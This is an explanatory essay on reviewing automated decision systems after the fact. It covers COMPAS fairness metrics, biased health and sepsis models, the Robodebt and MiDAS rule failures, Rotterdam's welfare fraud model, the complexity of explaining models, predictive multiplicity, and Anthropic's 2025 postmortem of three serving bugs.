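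*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica reviewed COMPAS without seeing its formula. Reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. They checked a random sample of 400 cases and found matching errors in 3.75 percent, give or take 1.8 points. They limited the analysis to people who were scored before trial and had two years of later records. They counted a score of five or more out of ten as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and a new arrest within those two years as reoffending.

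| Prediction and result | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica looked at the defendants who did not reoffend. COMPAS had rated 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants in this group (45 percent) as higher risk, compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants (23 percent). Northpointe, the developer, preferred to look at the defendants COMPAS had rated as higher risk and calculate how many reoffended. In ProPublica's own data, 63 percent of the Black defendants and 59 percent of the white defendants in that group did. The same 805 and 349 people count as errors in both calculations, but the denominators differ. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides were right by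 their own measure.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that better design could not have removed the conflict. In any group,

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the share of the group who reoffend. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders rated higher risk, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders rated low risk. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people rated higher risk who reoffend. In the Broward data, *p* was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. Suppose a new tool had a PPV of 60 percent and an FNR of 35 percent for both groups. Its FPR would be 45 percent for Black defendants and 28 percent for white defendants. The developer could equalize the FPRs only by letting the PPV or FNR differ between the groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in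 the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) contains a parallel proof about average scores.

More data would therefore not have settled the argument. The choice of measure depends on what the score is used for. Chouldechova shows that if a high rating brings a harsher penalty, unequal false positive rates mean that people who would not have reoffended fare worse in one group than in the other. This is a strong reason to use ProPublica's measure in bail and sentencing, but a much weaker one where a high rating brings extra support. Neither measure corrects for using arrests as a proxy for crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference in *p* comes from policing.

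ProPublica had also selected its population incorrectly. It kept people with less than two years of follow-up if they had reoffended, but left them out if they had not. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that this raised the overall reoffending rate in the data from 36.2 percent to 45.1 percent. The error affected the predictive values that mattered to Northpointe's case, but had little effect on the false positive rates behind ProPublica's main finding.

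Courts continued to use the risk assessment tool COMPAS. In *State v. Loomis*, also in 2016, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin held that a judge may consider COMPAS at sentencing if the pre-sentence report carries certain warnings. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) quotes these warnings, which state, among other things, that the developer does not disclose how it weighs the factors, that nobody has yet completed a validation study on a Wisconsin population, and that some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.

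### A health score that predicted cost

A reviewer who tests a score for calibration, the property that COMPAS's defenders relied on, can reach opposite conclusions depending on which outcome they choose. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care programmes. They obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and linked them to the patients' medical records and insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

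The software looked fair when judged by patients' costs but not when judged by their health. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, for example $5,147 and $4,995 a year at the median score. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health closed. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically enrolled patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

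This comparison needed only scores and health records. Selective labels were less of a problem than in lending, because the hospital recorded patients' illnesses whether or not they joined the programme. The programme might still have improved the health of those who joined, so the researchers ran several tests to rule out a large effect.

To explain the disparity, they also needed to know that the developer had trained the software to predict next year's medical spending as a stand-in for need. The software did not use race as an input, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of spending understated how ill they were. Doctors' judgment corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those actually enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that enrolled patients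 at random within each band of scores.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the finding. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then retrained the model to predict a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. The manufacturer's cooperation was unusual, and the researchers warn that other developers may not cooperate.

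### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital records software, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals had already adopted it when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) compared its stored scores with what happened to patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The comparison covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them.

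Wong and colleagues used the area under the curve, or AUC, to measure how well the scores ranked patients. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67 percent) and raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays. Only about one in eight alerts was for a patient with sepsis.

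Much of the disagreement came from how sepsis was defined. The University of Michigan explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that definition by recognising cases that doctors have already spotted. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one American health agencies use, and discarded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh, one of the researchers, did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but thought its definition was not the one that mattered to hospitals and patients.

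Results from one hospital system were also a weak basis for judging the model nationwide. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of this first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in November 2022, which each hospital system trains on its own patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluates it at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system in and around Boston. The model scored patients every 15 minutes between March and August 2024. The hospitals stored the scores without showing them to clinicians, so an alert could not prompt a treatment that changed the outcome under study. Mass General Brigham was testing the model before deciding whether to adopt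 it, and 78 other organisations were using this version by May 2025.

The researchers compared the same scores from 198,494 hospital visits with three established definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition used in American hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the one most common in research, and 0.85 under the one designed for public health surveillance. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 across the definitions. Under the research definition, the AUC also fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers kept only scores from before the first order for a lactic acid test, which doctors often request when they already suspect sepsis.

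The new version caught more cases but still raised many false alarms. At a threshold chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms, it found 82 percent of the cases that met the research definition of sepsis, and staff would have had to assess almost nine patients to find each one. A separate evaluation, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, covered 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. It found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, wide differences between institutions, and a heavy burden of alerts. The paper recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

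## What does a review find when the system follows written rules?

In a rule-based system, a reviewer can often trace a wrong decision to the line of code that caused it. The reviewer takes one disputed decision, works through the rules by hand with that day's inputs, and compares each step with the law. If a step departs from the law, the reviewer can search the records for every other decision that used the same step. Outside evaluators of Epic's sepsis model measured how often its scores were wrong, but they could not trace those errors to a line of code.

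### The faulty line in Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of benefits, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes how it worked. In outline, the rules were:

1. Take the person's income for a period from the tax office's records.
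2. Spread it evenly over the fortnights in that period.
3. Compare the figure for each fortnight with the income the person reported when claiming benefits.
4. If the two differ, ask the person to explain.
5. If the person does not explain the difference adequately, recalculate the benefit from the spread figure and demand the money back.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights of the year. She claims benefits only while she is out of work, and correctly reports that she has no income. The second step divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. To keep the sums simple, assume the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 in that fortnight.

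| Per fortnight | While working | While on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | None claimed | A$125 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$425 |

Over 13 fortnights the scheme would demand A$5,525 from someone who owed nothing. The tax office's total was accurate, and so was every calculation after the second step. But the law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight, and averaging gives that figure only for people with steady wages. Austaxpolicy found that more than 90 percent of benefit recipients whose income varied over the year had periods when they received over A$100 a fortnight above or below their average income.

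The fifth step turned a possible discrepancy into a debt. Someone who had moved house, or no longer had payslips from years earlier, could end up owing money because they had not shown that the average was wrong.

Once reviewers have found the second step, they can identify the people it affected by listing every debt calculated from averaged income, without sampling decisions. According to the Federal Court, the government unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them.

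Working out what each person owed is harder, because many patterns of fortnightly earnings add up to the same annual total. The reviewer needs payslips or an employer's records, which the tax data did not contain. Without them, the government cannot calculate the correct debt, although it can still cancel one that it has no lawful basis to claim.

### Five years from the first advice to the end

A royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. The Federal Court quotes its account of when officials knew of the fault. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Policy staff there added that a debt calculated this way might be wrong. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports that the commission found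 no evidence that the department passed the legal advice at the time to the Department of Human Services, which was designing the scheme.

The warning did reach ministers in another form, when a briefing in February 2015 told them that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March, the proposal drafted for Cabinet said that the plan needed no new legislation and, falsely, that the way of assessing income would not change. It did not mention averaging. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme.

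The commission concluded that Robodebt's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, but the scheme continued for almost three more years. The tribunal that heard benefit appeals rejected averaging in many cases, but the government kept using it for everyone else. The commission also found that the human services minister's media strategy had discouraged criticism and undermined the credibility of complaints.

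Several of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address these delays. One is that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they have not. Another is that they bring tribunal decisions raising significant legal issues to senior officials' attention. The Commission also recommended making the business rules and algorithms of automated systems available to independent experts. An expert who had seen Robodebt's second step could have spotted the problem quickly. But the officials who already knew about averaging needed a reason to act, so publishing the rules would have helped mainly by letting other people press them to do so.

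### MiDAS and the accusation of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with quarterly wages and accused people of fraud because of it. Its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), began handling claims in October 2013. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS automatically flagged a discrepancy in a claimant's records, sent a questionnaire, used a logic tree to decide whether the claimant had committed fraud, and started collecting the money. A logic tree is a fixed series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a conclusion.

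If someone earns US$6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the remaining eight, spreading the wages over all 13 weeks gives US$500 a week. The claimant therefore appears to have hidden earnings while out of work. According to *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a 2023 appeal ruling published by FindLaw, a claimant in this position who failed to return a questionnaire, or who chose certain multiple-choice answers, was found to have committed fraud. The finding became final if the claimant did not object within 30 days.

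Many claimants never received the finding. Kohl, a law professor who represented some of the accused, explains in *Automated Stategraft* that MiDAS reopened claims from as far back as 2007, and the agency sent notices to addresses that were years out of date. The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, on top of repayment, so a person accused of wrongly collecting US$10,000 faced a bill of US$50,000 before interest.

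The agency's first recheck covered 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93 percent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). This percentage describes only the first batch, though Kohl applies it to all of the more than 60,000 findings. The agency later included cases that staff had also worked on, after Congressman Sander Levin raised concerns about them, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results.

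| Who made the original finding | Cases rechecked | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | About 70% |

Reviewers upheld findings more often when an investigator had been involved, though the software may have sent investigators different kinds of cases. These totals leave out 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals, about 7 percent of all fraud findings from the period.

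Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency attributed 72 percent of 6,872 reversals to averaging wages over a quarter (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). It reversed these findings unless an employer supplied weekly wages, and employers often did not. These reversals therefore meant that the agency lacked proof of fraud, but they did not establish what the person had earned each week.

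In its final announcement, the agency gave a different main reason, saying that most people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the earlier count. It also means that the 70 percent figure is a rate of wrong fraud findings, and some of those people may still have been overpaid.

As in Australia, people inside the agency had warned about the problem. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, an earlier ruling in the same lawsuit, records testimony from Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the policy unit. He said he had advised against using the logic trees for fraud findings, but his advice was not followed. The agency's director switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff told her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. But when the US Department of Labor warned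 her the next month that an automated system may not make such findings, she replied that staff had found no such limit in the federal rules.

### Bank deposits and the South African grant

A short rule can also go wrong when the data lacks the information needed to apply it correctly. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, worth R370 a month, is meant for people with little or no income. The state checks applicants against their bank accounts and government databases. According to Wits University, one income test was whether any money had arrived in the account, so a loan from a relative or money held for someone else could count as income. The bank record shows the amount and the date, but a reviewer may have to ask the applicant what the money was for.

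The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, the year that new regulations restricted applications to the internet. That fall does not show how many refusals were wrong. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the organisations challenging the system told the court that the databases wrongly excluded people at a rate of 33 percent and that 99 percent of appeals failed. These figures come from one side of a lawsuit, but if they are roughly right, the appeals were correcting few of the errors, and an appeal that repeats the same bank check will usually give the same answer.

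The High Court's January 2025 ruling against the vetting system covered regulations including those authorising the bank and database checks. The court also ordered the government to allow applications in person, raise the income threshold in line with the cost of living and progressively increase the grant. In its appeal, the government argued that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). The judges heard the appeal on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by 25 November, when about 8 million people were receiving the grant. The government has also put its plan for a permanent replacement on hold until the ruling (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

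### Reopening and compensating past decisions

An operator can stop a faulty rule with one instruction. The operator then has to find the people affected, reopen decisions that may be legally final, decide them again on better evidence, and return any money it took. Compensating people for the consequences is a separate process and usually takes the longest.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS fraud findings |
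|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions began | July 2015 | October 2013 |
| Operator stopped them | November 2019 | August 2015 |
| Refunds | Mostly late 2020 | Under way in 2017 |
| First class-action payments | September 2022 | Early 2024 |
| Last payments expected | Mid-2028 or later | No later date announced |

Michigan's unemployment agency reopened tens of thousands of findings that nobody had appealed, and in August 2017 it was refunding more than US$20.8 million. Only 13 percent of the reversals it had counted by May required refunds. In the other cases, the agency often had not yet collected any money. When it settled a separate federal lawsuit that year, it agreed to obtain wage records that it could match to particular weeks. It also agreed to keep delaying collection during appeals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement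 in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017).

A refund does not make up for a lost home or a bankruptcy, so claimants sought compensation in a class action, *Bauserman*. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval of a US$20 million settlement. Far fewer people shared it than MiDAS had accused. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court had limited the case to people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reports that this left 8,205 people eligible and that 3,206 of them claimed, while the agency had estimated early on that more than 40,000 were affected.

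Proving that a decision was wrong does not make any particular official liable for it. In the *Cahoo* appeal, the judges ruled in favour of two agency supervisors without deciding whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional. The four remaining claimants did not lose money until months or years after the fraud findings, and the judges held that no clearly established law forbade the procedures in those circumstances. Claims against two contractors were still pending then.

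In Australia, the royal commission's work changed what the victims could claim. A first settlement, of about A$112 million, provided payments that Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* likens to interest on the money people had repaid. The commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not had when they settled. These supported a new allegation that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Two class action members sought to appeal against the first settlement in 2024, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second, with A$475 million in compensation.

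Its fixed payments depend on how the government calculated each debt and how much it collected. Take a person who received a demand for A$5,525:

| What happened to the debt | Fixed payment |
|---|---|
| It rested wholly on averaging, and the person repaid A$3,000 | A$1,750 |
| The person repaid A$3,000, and a recalculation put the true debt at A$1,000 | A$1,750 |
| The person repaid A$3,000, and a recalculation put the true debt at A$4,000 | A$1,000, with proof of loss |
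| It rested on averaging, and the person repaid nothing | A$1,000, with proof of loss |
| The agency calculated it from income details the person supplied, without averaging | None |

People can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may pay much more but requires evidence of how the debt harmed them. Compensation for a psychiatric illness, for example, can reach A$50,000. Assessors cannot calculate such losses from the faulty rule, because the same demand might annoy one person and make another ill. The settlement also covers some relatives of people who died, if the demand materially contributed to the death and the relative developed a psychiatric illness as a result. The court allowed up to A$60 million for running the process.

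About 125,000 people registered for the second settlement, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. The government also has to change the law so that the payments do not count as income, which would reduce the benefits of people still receiving benefits, as the Australian Department of Social Services explains in *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. Services Australia expects fixed payments to be made between October 2026 and March 2027, and payments for individual assessments to start in mid-2028, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026.

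## Why is a learned model harder to analyse after the fact?

A learned model is harder to analyse because its steps come from training rather than from a person who wrote them down. A reviewer can read every number in the model without finding anything that corresponds to a policy. With Robodebt, reviewers could trace the false debts to one written step and then compare that step with the law.

Lawyers and engineers often call this the black box problem, a phrase that covers several separate difficulties. *Around the Black Box* (Casale, 2021) uses the example of HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, used to score people's risk of reoffending. HART has 4.2 million decision points, but anyone who holds the model file can have a computer list every one that a person's data passed through. Casale therefore overstates the problem in arguing that even technical experts cannot trace a decision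 through such a system. It is much harder to turn that list into a reason that a court could assess.

### Size and interaction

Ten yes-or-no features allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible cases, so a reviewer can test all of them. With 315 features there are about 7 × 10⁹⁴ cases. A computer testing a billion cases a second would need about 2 × 10⁷⁸ years to test them all.

Having many features makes a model harder to analyse because features interact. If a model with 315 features adds a fixed number of points for each one, a reviewer can learn all the points with 316 tests, one on a starting case and one for each feature changed on its own. But if the effect of one feature depends on another, the reviewer also has to test 49,455 pairs, then about 5.2 million groups of three, and so on.

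A reviewer can measure how often a model was wrong using only the cases it actually decided. Explaining why it made a decision also requires running it on hypothetical cases. Checking whether a woman would have been flagged if she were a man takes one extra run, but finding which facts were enough to flag her, whatever else was true, may take a very large number of runs.

### What reporters learned from Rotterdam's model file

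Between 2017 and 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a learned model to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations. The city scored about 30,000 people and investigated roughly the 1,000 with the highest scores each year. Some investigations involved home visits in which officials reportedly counted toothbrushes. Reporters at the newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) obtained a working copy of the model from the city and based their investigation on it. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes their work.

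The model uses 315 features and 500 small decision trees. Each tree sorts a person by up to nine questions and assigns a number. The software then combines the 500 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Training builds each tree to correct errors left by the earlier ones, so a single tree means little on its own.

To isolate the effect of gender, the reporters made two copies of the data, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and scored both. In the original data, women's scores were on average 0.01 higher than men's. In the altered copies the gap was nearly 0.02, so other differences between the men and women had hidden part of the effect. The gap was 0.022 for people without children and 0.018 for people with them, so being a woman added different amounts to different women's scores.

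Combinations of features had much larger effects. When the reporters gave everyone in the data the characteristics of a migrant mother, the model was more than five times as likely to flag them as when everyone had the characteristics of a single Dutch man. The reporters could not test every combination, so they built these profiles from features that raised scores individually and from interviews with people the city had investigated. They could have missed features that matter only in combination. The method also creates unlikely people, such as a parent over 60 with a young child, and the model's scores for them may have no practical importance.

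The model file alone does not show why the model gave young people such high scores. To find out, the reporters needed the training data, which the city had refused to release but had accidentally left in the code of a file of charts. The data included 52 people under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880. The model's scores for the youngest recipients were therefore based on very few examples, even though age was its most important feature.

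The data did not include the results of the fraud investigations, so Braun and colleagues could show whom the model treated as suspicious, but not whether it was wrong more often about women than about men.

### How hard it is to find a reason

An invented fraud check shows how one decision can have several correct explanations. It gives 4 points for a recent move, 2 for a missed appointment, 2 for sharing a home and 1 for debts, and flags anyone with 5 points or more. A man who has moved and missed an appointment, but lives alone and has no debts, gets 6 points and is flagged.

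- **The smallest change that flips the decision** is one fact. If he had kept the appointment, he would have 4 points.
- **The smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision** has two members. The move and the missed appointment give him 6 points whatever his housing and debts.
- **The share of completions that keep the decision** depends on which facts the reviewer holds fixed. If only the move is fixed, the other three facts can combine in eight ways, and the check flags him in seven.

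Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how difficult these questions are for decision diagrams (which include decision trees), linear models and neural networks. A linear model adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, as the fraud check does. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, with a simple adjustment to the results after each layer.

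| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that flips the decision? | Quick | Quick | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Quick | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does a given set of facts guarantee it? | Quick | Quick | coNP-complete |
| How many completions give a certain result? | Quick | #P-complete | #P-complete |

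A computation is "quick" if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. For a coNP-complete problem, one counterexample is enough to show that the answer is no, but finding it may take extremely long. The Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem has both difficulties, since there are many sets of facts to try and the computer must rule out every counterexample to each. A #P-complete problem requires counting all the solutions, which computer scientists believe is harder still.

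Linear models are mostly easy to analyse because a program can rank the features by how much each contributed to the decision. To find the smallest change that would reverse the decision, it flips the features with the largest contributions first. In a decision diagram, the program works backwards from the endpoints and records at each branch the fewest changes needed to reach the opposite result.

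Simple models can also be hard to analyse. Finding the smallest guaranteeing set is NP-complete even for a decision tree. Counting completions is hard for linear models, although a program can approximate the count quickly, and can calculate it exactly if the weights are small whole numbers. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) adds that finding the smallest change is intractable for decision lists and decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. People often write rules in that form, so these problems can arise without a learned model. With written rules, however, a reviewer can usually find out what each rule was for.

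Rotterdam's 500 trees are harder to explain than one tree. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, show that finding the smallest change that would alter a decision becomes NP-complete in a large collection of trees, even if every tree is tiny. With a small, fixed number of trees, most questions about a decision can be answered quickly. The methods for doing so go through combinations of endpoints, one from each tree. A tree with nine questions has ten endpoints, so three such trees give 1,000 combinations and 500 give 10⁵⁰⁰. With linear models, combining just two is enough to make the smallest change hard to find.

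More recent work separates the effect of feature interactions from that of model size. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up the results, so the features cannot interact. A program can find the smallest guaranteeing set for such a model with a number of checks that grows only in proportion to the number of features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proves that if even small groups of features may interact, the search can become as hard as for an unrestricted neural network. The search is manageable if the interactions are sparse and the groups overlap little.

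It can also be easier to describe a model's general behaviour than to explain one of its decisions. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026), a program can quickly find a set of features that is enough, on average across a dataset, to fix the model's predictions with a chosen probability. The set would no longer be enough if any feature were removed. Finding such a set for a single decision is NP-hard, even for a decision tree. An auditor could use the dataset-wide set to learn what a system generally relies on, but it would not explain why a particular claimant was refused.

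All these results describe the worst case. No known method is quick for every model of a given kind, but a particular model may still be easy to analyse. A neural network with 20 yes-or-no features has only 1,048,576 possible cases, which a laptop can check. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases as a limitation. Reviewers can also accept an answer that isn't the smallest. They can start with all the facts and go through them one at a time, removing each only if a verification program confirms that the decision still holds without it. Refaeli and colleagues note that the remaining set has no redundant facts, but it may not be the smallest possible and can depend on the order of removal.

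### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even a complete explanation of one model does not explain why the operator used it instead of another. Models with similar overall accuracy can decide the same person's case differently, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. For example, if two models are each wrong about 10 people in 100, and they are wrong about different people, they disagree about 20.

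Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, measured how often similarly accurate models disagree about the same person. They studied the task done by RisCanvi, a tool that prison staff in Catalonia have used since 2009 to help assess the risk of reoffending. They built 78 alternative models from records of past releases, all with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed about a random person 91 percent of the time, but all 78 agreed on only about 70 percent of the people. For the other 30 percent, about 560 people, the prediction depended on which model was used.

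Both percentages can be correct because one differing prediction is enough to create a conflict. If 77 models make the same prediction for someone and one makes a different prediction, only 77 of the 3,003 possible pairs of models disagree. Most of the conflicts concerned people close to the threshold. The models' weights for individual features varied widely, so models could reach the same prediction for different reasons.

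A reviewer can still work out how the model in use reached its prediction for a person in the disputed group. But the data give no good reason to prefer that prediction to the opposite one from an equally accurate model, so the person's result depends partly on which model the developer chose. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) quotes an earlier description of this as a "crisis of justifiability", and gives the example of a loan that one model refuses and an equally accurate one would approve.

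Singh and Castillo say earlier studies, including some of COMPAS data, often found substantial disagreement between models, so the thirty percent figure is not a general rate. They suggest their own models may have agreed more because every model had to treat worse indicators as raising the risk and have similar gaps in error rates between groups.

The researchers propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces. Among people released in 2019, this wrongly classed 28 percent of those who did not reoffend as likely reoffenders, compared with 43 percent for single models that the researchers had trained without trying to reduce the gaps between groups. But it missed 31 percent of those who did reoffend, compared with 17 percent for the single models. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recommends the more modest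 step of measuring and reporting how much comparable models disagree about each person. A reviewer with that figure could tell whether the choice of model mattered to a past decision.

When people make the final decision, disagreement between models may not affect the outcome. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this at a selective American university in 2022. They trained one model on a single year of admissions and another on two years. The models were similarly accurate but placed 73.2 percent of 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

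Where the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero (95 percent interval about −0.2 to 1.1). Only about 4 percent of these applicants got in, so the experiment does not rule out that their chances rose by a quarter. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone. The result is therefore weak evidence about an office like the one in Telangana, where officials accepted the software's output without a visit.

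### Faults outside the model

A reviewer who understands a model may still have the wrong version of it, or be examining a decision it did not influence. Rotterdam retrained its model every year. The version that the reporters obtained was in use in 2020 and 2021, and only 70 percent of its features matched those of the version from 2017 and 2018, so a reviewer could not reliably use it to explain why the city investigated someone in 2018. The city also chose some people at random or through themed investigations, so the model may have played no part in a particular case. Many people also had the code 0 in the feature that recorded the language they spoke, and the city admitted it did not understand that code.

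Faults outside the model can also overlap. In August and September 2025, users of Claude, a family of language models made by Anthropic, complained of poor answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the poor answers to three separate bugs in the systems that run the models.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | A routing fault begins to send about 0.8 percent of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers meant for very long inputs |
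| 25 August | A wrong setting on one type of chip starts to put stray Thai or Chinese characters, or obvious coding errors, into some answers |
| 25 or 26 August | New code for choosing words exposes a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip |
| 29 August | A routine change in how the company spreads traffic across servers makes the routing fault worse |
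| 31 August | In the worst hour, the routing fault affects 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests |
| 2 September | Engineers reverse the wrong setting |
| 4 September | Engineers correct the routing and withdraw the new code from one model, Haiku 3.5 |
| 12 September | They withdraw it from another model, Opus 3 |

The third bug, which took the longest to understand, affected the weighted draw that picks each next word. In December 2024 engineers had noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most likely word, and they added a workaround. They later traced the fault to parts of the program that calculated at different levels of precision. For example, if two words have probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4009, rounding to two decimal places makes them equal, while a more precise calculation ranks the first word higher.

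In August they rewrote the code to correct this and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely words. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and when the chips processed certain numbers of requests together. Its behaviour also depended on which operations ran before or after it and even on whether debugging tools were switched on, and the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

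Anthropic gives several reasons for the slow diagnosis. The first complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. The company's standard tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that nobody had reported. Each bug also caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a common cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, engineers did not at first connect them with that day's change in traffic.

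Averages also made it hard to see how many people the routing fault affected. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Later messages in the same exchange tended to go to the same server, so some users had a much worse experience than one would expect from the overall percentages.

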